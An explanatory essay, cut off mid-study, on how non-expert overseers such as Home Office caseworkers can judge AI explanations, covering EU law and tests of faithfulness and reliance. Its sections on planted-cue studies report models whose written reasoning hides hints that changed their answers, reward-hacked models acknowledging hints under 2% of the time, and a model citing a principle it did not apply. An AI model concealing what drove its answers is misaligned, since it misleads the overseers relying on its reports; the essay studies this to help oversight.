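# Explaining the behaviour of AI systems to non-expert overseers: faithfulness, usability and the use of analogies

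## Who are the non-expert overseers of AI, and what must they be able to judge?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means making particular people responsible for monitoring an AI system and for correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. Many of these people know the work the system does, or are accountable for its results, but have never studied machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A non-expert overseer is someone responsible for judging or stopping an AI system who lacks training in machine learning, in the task's subject matter, or in both. Such overseers can usually see the system's inputs and outputs but do not understand the steps between them. Researchers, regulators and courts often look to explanations to provide that understanding. The information an explanation must contain depends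 on the decision the overseer has to make.

### The caseworker's decision

The British Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, gives its enforcement staff a tool named Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The tool sorts records and recommends which action a caseworker might consider next, and the caseworker accepts or rejects the recommendation. The *Decision notice* (2024) of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator for data protection and freedom of information, records the ministry's account that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that an acceptance has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system. Privacy International, a campaign group, objected that, according to the disclosed documents, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The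 group's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* brought IPIC before the ICO again in August 2025.

The caseworker must first judge whether the tool's recommendation is right for this person. Nobody has time to work through every record from scratch, so the caseworker must also judge in what sort of case the tool tends to fail. The caseworker must then decide whether a doubt is large enough to act on and, if so, whether to reject the one recommendation or tell a superior that something is wrong with the tool itself.

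IPIC makes these judgements easier because, by the ministry's account, it is not a trained model. It applies rules that include or exclude certain conditions, so someone in the ministry could in principle state the rule behind any recommendation. The ICO let the ministry withhold parts of the user guides because migrants could use them to keep their own cases at low priority, so outsiders cannot see the rules in full.

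Asylum caseworkers in the same ministry have a harder task. According to Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, one of their tools uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to summarise interview transcripts, and another uses the same model to search country policy documents. Both write new text, so either can omit a fact that matters to the decision, and nobody can explain the output by citing a rule, because nobody wrote one. A summary that leaves out a date decisive to the claim may read as smoothly as a complete one, and the caseworker can find the omission only by going back to the transcript, which is the work the tool is meant to save.

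It is unclear how widely the summarising tool is used. Open Rights Group dates its rollout to April 2026, but the Home Office minister Norris (2026) said it was not yet fully operational in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament of 28 April. According to another ministry answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the policy search tool has no standard operating procedure, though caseworkers had training on it and all staff had to take a general AI course in 2025.

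### Kinds of overseer

The asylum caseworker is an expert in asylum cases but a layperson in AI, a common position among overseers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) observes that oversight typically falls to experts in the task or to people specially trained to detect AI failures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI tool that highlights suspect regions on a head CT scan and estimates the probability of bleeding. A radiologist can check the highlighted region against the scan and years of experience, but medical training gives little help in understanding why the model returned that probability. A judge who receives a computed risk score knows the law and the case file but has much the same difficulty with the score.

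A lay user lacks expertise even in the task the AI performs. Someone with diabetes whose pump doses insulin automatically may be the only person present when a dose is wrong, and usually has neither a physician's knowledge nor an engineer's. Automated insulin delivery is one of four domains in which Gaube and colleagues tried out their oversight framework, along with hiring, air traffic control and medical diagnosis.

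Board members, auditors and legislators rarely see individual outputs and instead judge AI systems through documents. When asked in a parliamentary question whether people would learn that AI had played a part in assessing their asylum case, Norris described acceptance tests, staff training, an inbox for reporting faults and an auditable log of the questions that staff put to the tool. A legislator has to judge from a reply like this whether the arrangement as a whole catches errors. An explanation of why the tool produced a particular summary would be of little use for that judgement, though it is exactly what the caseworker needs.

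### What oversight consists of

The framework of Gaube and colleagues grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and covers all these positions. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign the role and train the person who fills it. Under this definition, even a conscientious overseer is ineffective if their presence does not reduce the likelihood or severity of harm.

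Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight. At the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in the report on one patient. At the systemic layer, a developer monitors results across many patients for drift (a change in the model's performance over time) and retrains the model if necessary. At the compliance layer, a hospital officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance by ordering retraining based on patient reports. One person can hold several of these roles.

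Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for signals, in which relevant information must reach the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable action must be available at that moment. An explanation can supply a signal or help someone interpret one, but it cannot give a caseworker the authority to reject a recommendation or the time to think about it, and a lack of either may explain much failed oversight. Gaube and colleagues read the research as showing that explanations do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention. They also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

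How much an overseer needs to understand also depends on how much the organisation expects of them. The least demanding form of oversight in the framework is taking over when the system reaches the limits of its competence. Detecting errors is more demanding, and appropriate reliance is the most demanding. It means following the system when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong, ideally so well that person and machine together do better than either alone.

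### What overseers ask for

Faas and colleagues had twelve people check an AI's grading and then say what they had lacked. There were two groups of three computer science students and two groups of three psychologists (doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher), all with experience of grading. They had twenty minutes to check the marks that OpenAI's o4-mini had given to two exercises with 41 answers each. Most of them began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the results, which they found inefficient and frustrating. On reflection, they proposed checking only where errors seemed likely or serious: answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and answers from students close to failing.

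Faas and colleagues sorted the overseers' wishes into four requirements. Overseers wanted a clear understanding of their role, insight into the AI's abilities and how it reaches decisions, a contribution that felt meaningful, and exchange with other overseers and with the AI. The requests for insight covered both single cases, such as highlighting the words in an answer that had decided the mark, and the system in general, such as accuracy figures that would show where it was weak. One psychologist suspected that knowing so little about the system made it hard to stop grading and start overseeing.

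The workshops did not test whether granting these wishes would have helped anyone catch more wrong marks. Several participants wanted the AI to appear as a humanlike colleague they could discuss its decisions with, a feature that Faas and colleagues think might increase bias. The workshops also provide little evidence about overseers who understand neither the subject nor the AI, because there were only twelve participants, all of whom knew the subject and half of whom studied computer science.

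### Why the inner steps do not explain themselves

One participant wanted to see the steps the AI took to reach its decision. A neural network is the kind of program behind today's language models and most image classifiers. Anyone who has the program can see all of these steps, but almost nobody can make use of them.

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. The input, such as a scan or a sentence, is first converted into a list of numbers. A basic layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products along with stored constants, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. In symbols, the layer returns *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the list it receives, *W* holds the weights, *b* is the list of constants and *f* is the simple function. The list that a layer computes for a given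 input is called its activation, and it becomes the input to the next layer. The last layer's output is a score for each possible answer in a classifier, and a probability for each possible next piece of text in a language model. An automatic procedure sets the weights during training, so engineers don't choose them individually. The procedure measures the error on an example, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a vast number of times.

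An invented credit model has a single layer that computes a single sum. Monthly income in thousands of euros has a weight of 1, and each missed payment has a weight of −2. An applicant with an income of 3 and two missed payments scores 3 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −1, which the activation function turns into 0, and the lender refuses. The weights explain this refusal because each applies to something with a name, and anyone can work out that with one missed payment the score would have been 1. If the model had a second layer, its weights would apply to the first layer's activation, whose numbers have no names. A large language model has many such layers and billions of weights.

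Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models and record every activation. This helps researchers a great deal. A caseworker who downloaded the weights would have a complete specification of the model's arithmetic but would still not know why the model had left a date out of a summary.

### Kinds of explanation

In oversight, an explanation is an account of how or why a system produced an output. A post hoc explanation is one that a person or a second program produces after the output exists, often by changing the input and observing the effect on the output. A concept-level explanation names the human-recognisable features that counted for or against an output, as when a lender tells an applicant that two missed payments weighed against her. A self-explanation is a language model's account of its own output, including its visible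 step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought. The same computation generates the self-explanation and the answer, so the fluency of a self-explanation does not prove that it is true.

An analogy explains an unfamiliar thing, the target, by comparing it to a familiar one, the source, whose parts are related in similar ways. A trainer might tell caseworkers that the summarising tool is like a new clerk who writes well but leaves things out. The comparison is quick to grasp and gives a sensible warning. It also suggests, perhaps wrongly, that the tool could list what it left out if asked, as an honest clerk could.

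An explanation can be faithful, usable or plausible without being all three. Faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the output. Usability is how well it helps its intended reader to understand, predict or decide correctly. A full record of a large network's arithmetic is perfectly faithful, but a caseworker could not use it. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems, and a plausible explanation may be neither faithful nor usable.

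### What the law requires

European law already contains versions of both demands. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by their use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a provider to deliver such a system in a form that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. The form must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in policing, migration and border control.

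This list comes close to covering the caseworker's three judgements, but it does not require the provider to explain why the system produced a particular output. The closest item mentions the interpretation tools and methods "available", without specifying what happens when there are none.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law of 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Those uses are in fields such as migration, employment, education and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Act does not bind the British Home Office, but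 immigration authorities in member states will have to take it into account.

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires automated decisions to be explained to the people they affect, and on 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled on what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit rating company, found her credit standing insufficient. The GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked what the company had to give her in practice. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used, and how.

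That sentence requires an explanation to describe the procedure "actually applied" and to be understandable to the customer. A simple story about some other procedure fails the first requirement, however easily she might follow it. The Court held that merely communicating an algorithm fails the second, because it is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that a detailed description of every step is not sufficient either. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest a decision, and they cannot do that if they cannot follow the explanation. According to the press release, it might also be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. For the invented credit model, this takes one line. For a large network, someone has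 to establish it by experiment, and the release does not specify how a customer or a court could check that the resulting account is true.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that in such a case the company must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. The first reader of the full account may therefore be a judge or an official, who is quite likely a non-expert too.

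The person affected by a decision holds the right to this explanation, which applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. The Home Office relied on a related distinction when it told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations, which staff are free to reject. The boundary is not sharp, since in the Austrian case the phone company refused the contract and the rating company only supplied the assessment. But where a caseworker does make the decision, the affected person may lose this right and then has to depend on how well the caseworker understood the recommendation.

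## What makes an explanation faithful, and how is that tested?

When the Court of Justice required a rating company to describe the procedure "actually applied", it was asking for what AI researchers call faithfulness. Neither the customer nor a judge can tell from an explanation's wording whether it is faithful, so someone has to compare it with what the system does. Researchers widely use two tests. One checks whether an observer who has read the explanation gets better at predicting the system's answers to altered inputs. The other adds a cue that changes the system's answer and checks whether its stated reasoning mentions the cue.

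### True to the system, or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) is the usual reference for the difference between faithfulness and plausibility, though they credit earlier authors with both ideas. They complained that many researchers conflated the two, often without saying which one they were measuring.

The invented credit model shows that an explanation can be faithful even when the decision is wrong, and that a believable explanation can be false. The model refuses an applicant with an income of 3 and two missed payments. Suppose that she missed only one payment and a clerk entered the second by mistake. The refusal is wrong, because the correct record would score 1. "Refused because of two recorded missed payments" is still a faithful explanation, and it is useful because she can see which entry to dispute. Suppose instead that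 the lender's letter gives a recent change of job as the reason. She may well believe it, since lenders do worry about such things, but the explanation is false because the model has no input for employment history.

A plausible explanation is therefore not necessarily correct or faithful, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) includes this point in its definition of "plausible". Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, apply the point to language models, whose explanations often persuade people even when the answer is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for her.

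Readers' ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility, not its faithfulness, because a reader who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a program that claims to highlight the words behind each of a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the others and decide better as a result, although every highlight misstates what the model relied on.

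A test of faithfulness must compare an explanation with the system's own behaviour, and the explanation must be able to fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that some explanation methods give the same output even after researchers have randomised the model's weights, so that output cannot explain anything about the model.

Few explanation methods will pass a faithfulness test on every input, because an explanation is shorter than the computation it describes and leaves out information that will matter for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should stop looking for single counterexamples and instead measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. A method might be faithful enough when the model's task is judging the tone of film reviews, but not when it is answering questions.

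### Predicting the answer to an altered input

Simulatability is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict what the system will do on new inputs. A faithful explanation ought to help, because anyone who knows the criteria behind one decision can apply them to a similar case. The most extensive recent test of this idea comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. It runs as follows:

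1. The system answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a counterfactual, a similar question that differs in a detail or two.
3. An observer who knows the original question and answer predicts the system's answer to the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The system answers the counterfactual, and the researchers score both predictions.

Let *A*₀ be the share of correct predictions without explanations and *A*₁ the share with them. Then

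simulatability gain = *A*₁ − *A*₀

normalised simulatability gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

The subtraction is necessary because an observer can often guess the second answer from the first. The division adjusts for how many mistakes there were to correct. A normalised gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative value means they misled the observers.

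Observers' predictions about Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, were right 74.0% of the time without its explanations and 81.4% of the time with them, a gain of 7.4 percentage points. The normalised gain is the net reduction in mistakes as a share of the mistakes made without explanations. For every 1,000 predictions, the explanations reduced mistakes from 260 to 186, so the normalised gain is 74/260, or about 28%. The two measures can rank models differently. Qwen 3 8B had a larger gain than Gemini 3 Flash in percentage points (8.1 against 7.8) but a smaller normalised gain (29% against 31%), because observers made fewer mistakes about Gemini without explanations.

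Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. A typical question described a patient and asked whether he had heart disease, or described an employee and asked whether she would soon leave. Every question had two possible answers. The counterfactuals were existing entries in the same datasets that differed from the original in at most two features. Earlier researchers had often inserted random words or had a language model invent the changes, which can produce medically impossible patients. Five language models served as observers, and the researchers averaged their scores.

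Explanations helped for all 18 models. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or from 11.0% to 36.5% when normalised, so the best explanations removed about a third of the observers' mistakes. The normalised gain also varied widely by topic, at 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. On those dilemmas, some models' explanations increased the observers' mistakes, and the normalised gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%.

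One of the dilemmas gives a real example of the problem with the lender's false letter. A vehicle will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, the same principle meant continuing and killing the women, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. The explanation reads like a respectable moral position, and nobody could have found the fault in it without running the second case. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, and in around 7% for the strongest models.

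It is harder to determine how much of the gain is evidence of faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. If any sensible explanation would do, the swap should make no difference. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, and the researchers take this as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, most of the benefit seems to come from criteria that competent models share. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from another family, which were produced without access to what went on inside GPT-5. Only the remaining 4.2 points seem to reflect information specific to GPT-5.

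Some of the gain also came from correcting a bias in the observers, which predicted too often that the answer would change when they had no explanations. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, expected a different answer in 35.4% of the cases in which the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18.2%. Mayne and colleagues count this correction as a benefit of the explanations, but a one-line warning that small changes rarely alter the answer might have achieved part of it. The two strongest observers had less of this bias and gained only about 5 points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

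A system's answers may also vary for reasons that no explanation would mention. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can answer differently when someone repeats the question or removes a comma, and they criticise tests that treat a single run as conclusive. Mayne and colleagues checked the effect of repetition for two models. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%, but the actual gain was 35.6%. Inconsistency therefore explains part of the shortfall from 100%, but most of it has other causes.

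### When the observers are people

Results for language models as observers may not carry over to non-expert human overseers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested 28 volunteers in the observer's role. In each trial, the volunteers saw a yes-or-no general-knowledge question, the answer given by a "robot" (in fact GPT-4) and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, without the robot's explanation in the first phase and with it in the second.

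Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The gain in accuracy could well be chance, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that their study was small and had little power to detect small effects. Some of the added confidence may come from looking at a problem twice. Even so, people became much more confident while their predictions hardly improved, which is a bad result for anyone whose job is to notice when a system is about to go wrong.

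The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up, and did little when the follow-up changed a condition it had not mentioned. Sometimes the explanation misled them. One participant noted that it had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the robot would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth present this as an example of a persuasive detail drawing someone away from a correct first guess.

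Language models in the same role gained far more, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The comparison is rough, because the models also judged explanations by two other systems and could decline to guess, so some of their gain may come from guessing more often. But on the items that people had judged, the language model's prediction matched the human one only about 60% of the time, with two possible answers, so language models are evidently poor stand-ins for human readers. The large gains that Mayne and colleagues measured show that the explanations contain usable information, but how much of it a caseworker would extract is unknown.

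### Which form of explanation predicts best

A feature attribution is a post hoc explanation that scores parts of the input by their influence on the output. Its claim to faithfulness is based on measured effects, not on the system's own account of its behaviour. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, turned such scores into sentences and compared them with explanations the models had written themselves.

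They used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which the passage did not answer. Three small open-weight models answered the questions, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to the second question in each pair. A prediction counted only if it matched the model's answer exactly. Chain-of-thought reasoning raised the share of exact matches by 18.4 to 24.0 percentage points. A plain statement of the most influential sentence in the passage raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points, and a short justification written after the answer raised it by 2.8 to 4.5. Naming the single most influential word had almost no effect. When another language model rewrote the statement of the most influential sentence in more fluent prose, the gain fell to about 2 points.

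The last result may matter most to an overseer, because a designer would be inclined to show the fluent version. Chain of thought's advantage is less certain. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so much of its content was about the passage rather than the model. In one published example, the reasoning already discusses the subject of the second question, which nearly reveals the answer. Hong and Roth doubt that such leakage explains the whole advantage.

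The ranking also varies between studies. In the experiment with yes-or-no questions, chain of thought and after-the-fact justifications helped language models about equally. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, the explanation addressed to the user was more informative than the reasoning behind it, perhaps because it was shorter, averaging 135 words against 722. The longest record of a system's reasoning may therefore not be the most useful guide to its behaviour for an overseer.

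### Planting a cue

The other test is to add something to a question and see whether the answer changes. If it does, researchers know that the addition influenced the answer, and they can check whether the explanation mentions it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method for chain of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that they added biasing features to the prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed authority. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration for modern language models.

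Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt told them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning is a better record of how a model reaches its answer. As Young reports, they planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. When training had increased a model's use of such hints, a form of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task), the reasoning acknowledged them in under 2% of cases. Length is not a sign of faithfulness either, because reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged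 it.

Young repeated the test in March 2026 with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model first answered a question without a hint. It then answered the same question with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option, for instance that a Stanford professor favoured it, or that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to exactly that option, which happened 10,276 times. The acknowledgement rate is

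acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was almost unrelated to the number of parameters a model used. DeepSeek-R1, the only model tested in both studies, scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the other. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

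The definition of faithfulness matters a great deal. Young classified the reasoning in two ways. In the first, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three language models decided the cases where it found none.

| Hint | Rate by Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate by word search and panel |
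|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The option that the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models disclosed the professor's view almost always according to the word search, but about half the time under the stricter criterion. Both figures may be right, since reasoning can mention the professor's view in passing and then present the conclusion as independent. No human labels exist to show which method is more accurate, so the rates are better for comparing models under one method than for measuring honesty. Under the stricter criterion, the models disclosed social pressure least often, and ordinary users exert that sort of influence without noticing.

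An overseer may never see the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A caseworker who sees only the answer and its short justification would therefore miss most of these acknowledgements.

### Is an omission a falsehood?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the omission of a hint does not by itself show that an explanation is unfaithful. A language model performs a vast number of operations simultaneously, so any account of its computation in sentences has to leave some out. An account that omits one influence may be incomplete but still accurate about the influences it names.

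They support this with experiments on three small models. At least 80% of the explanations counted as unfaithful under the planted-cue test. The researchers then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was using the reasoning rather than attaching it to an answer it had already reached. The answer changed in more than 20% of the cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. Many of the explanations also counted as faithful under a test that alters the model's internals.

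Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. They reasoned that if an explanation omits a hint only because it has limited room and must be selective, the hint should appear in some of the attempts. For the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention. By this reasoning, lack of room does not seem to fully explain those omissions.

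The 90% figure also offers limited reassurance to an overseer, who normally reads one explanation rather than sixteen. If every attempt on every question had the same chance *p* of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which is 0.89 when *p* is only 0.13. The objection refutes the claim that chain of thought is empty rationalisation, but it is little help to someone who needs to know whether a particular influence affected the answer.

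Mayne and colleagues also object that planted cues work only on models that fall for them, so the test becomes less effective as models improve. In the models Young tested, hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers on average, depending on the model. The objection may apply more to the leading proprietary systems, which his study did not include.

### Why an explanation can pass one test and fail the other

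Suppose a lender replaces the simple credit model with a language model. The new model refuses people with two or more missed payments, and also anyone whose file contains a note that the branch manager is doubtful. Its explanations always cite the payment record. If the test alters only payments and income, an observer who reads the explanations will predict most decisions correctly, so the explanations will have a high simulatability gain. But the observer will wrongly predict approval if the note is added to a file that would otherwise be approved. The test therefore exposes the omission only if its counterfactuals add or remove the note.

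Zaman and Srivastava point out that an explanation can contain enough for an observer to reproduce the answer and still leave out a planted cue. Conversely, an explanation might disclose the manager's note but describe the rest of the decision so vaguely that nobody could predict the next case from it.

A high simulatability gain gives a credit officer reason to expect that such explanations contain real information about how the system treats cases like those in the test. But the gain is an average that includes the misleading cases, so the particular explanation she is reading may still be misleading. If the observers in the test were language models, the gain also does not guarantee that she will predict the system's behaviour any better. A low acknowledgement rate gives her reason not to treat an omission as evidence that a factor had no influence. If the explanation does not mention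 the manager's note, the note may still have determined the decision. A high rate shows only that the system usually discloses the kinds of cue that the testers planted.

To check whether a particular fact affected a decision, an overseer can ask someone to change that fact and rerun the case, rather than rely on the explanation. The case needs to be rerun several times because the answer may vary between runs.

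## What makes an explanation usable, and when does it only reassure?

Rerunning a case several times takes much longer than reading an explanation, so most overseers will do it only when something has made them doubt the output. A usable explanation would raise doubt when the system is wrong and remove it when the system is right. In many experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right. The clearest exceptions come from tasks where the explanation made the answer easy to check.

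### Liking, understanding, predicting and deciding

Someone who calls an explanation helpful may have liked it, understood it, become better at predicting what the system will do, or made a better decision. Researchers measure these effects in different ways, and an explanation can have one without the others.

Liking is the easiest to measure, because a questionnaire is enough. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation, and found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. Participants in that study did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues note in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which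 even explanations with no justifying content led people to trust a system.

Feeling that you understand something is also a poor guide to whether you do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's belief that they understand how things work in far more detail than they do. Their participants rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and locks, then rated it lower after writing out how a device worked, because trying to explain it revealed gaps that familiarity had hidden. In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who read feature attributions for a model's individual predictions. These people also rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

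A caseworker who has read a sensible reason for each of forty recommendations could easily feel that she knows how the tool works. Her supervisor could check by testing how well she predicts its recommendations, but a good score would not guarantee good decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, warn that tests in which people guess a model's output can mislead us about whether explanations improve their decisions. For example, a credit officer who knows that the model refuses everyone with two recorded missed payments may predict every refusal, but she could still miss that a clerk had recorded one of the missed payments by mistake.

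### Counting good and bad reliance

The accuracy of a person's final decisions does not reveal how she used the advice. If she and the system both chose the right answer, she may have ignored the system entirely. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide twice, once before seeing the advice and once after it. They count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is correct. This yields two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

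RAIR = cases in which a person who was wrong adopts correct advice / all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was correct

RSR = cases in which a person who was right resists wrong advice / all cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose that a credit officer decides ten loan applications, sees a tool's advice on each and decides again.

| Her first decision | The tool's advice | Cases | Her final decision |
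|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | Right in both |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | She adopts the advice in 3 and keeps her own answer in 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | She keeps her own answer in 1 and adopts the advice in 2 |

The first three cases don't count toward either measure because she and the tool agreed. Her RAIR is 3/4, or 75%, and her RSR is 1/3, or about 33%. She under-relied on the tool once, when she rejected correct advice, and over-relied on it twice, when she gave up a correct answer. She would have been right five times on her own, while the tool and her final decisions were each right six times.

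Now suppose that the tool adds explanations so persuasive that she always gives in. Her RAIR rises to 100% and her RSR falls to zero, but she is still right six times. A manager who looked only at accuracy would see no change, although the officer no longer contributes anything. If the explanations had instead helped her to resist one more piece of wrong advice, she would have been right seven times, more often than she or the tool alone. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for this result:

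accuracy of person with AI > max(accuracy of person alone, accuracy of AI alone)

Other researchers define over-reliance differently. Vasconcelos and colleagues include any failure to correct a wrong answer, so the third case, in which the officer and the tool were both wrong, would count too. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, someone who abandons a wrong answer for correct advice shows "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. The review finds that researchers have done little to establish whether the schemes are valid across different kinds of task. Readers therefore can't interpret a reported fall in over-reliance without knowing which definition the researchers used.

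Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone received advice from a simple text classifier, and half also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. The classifier was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong.

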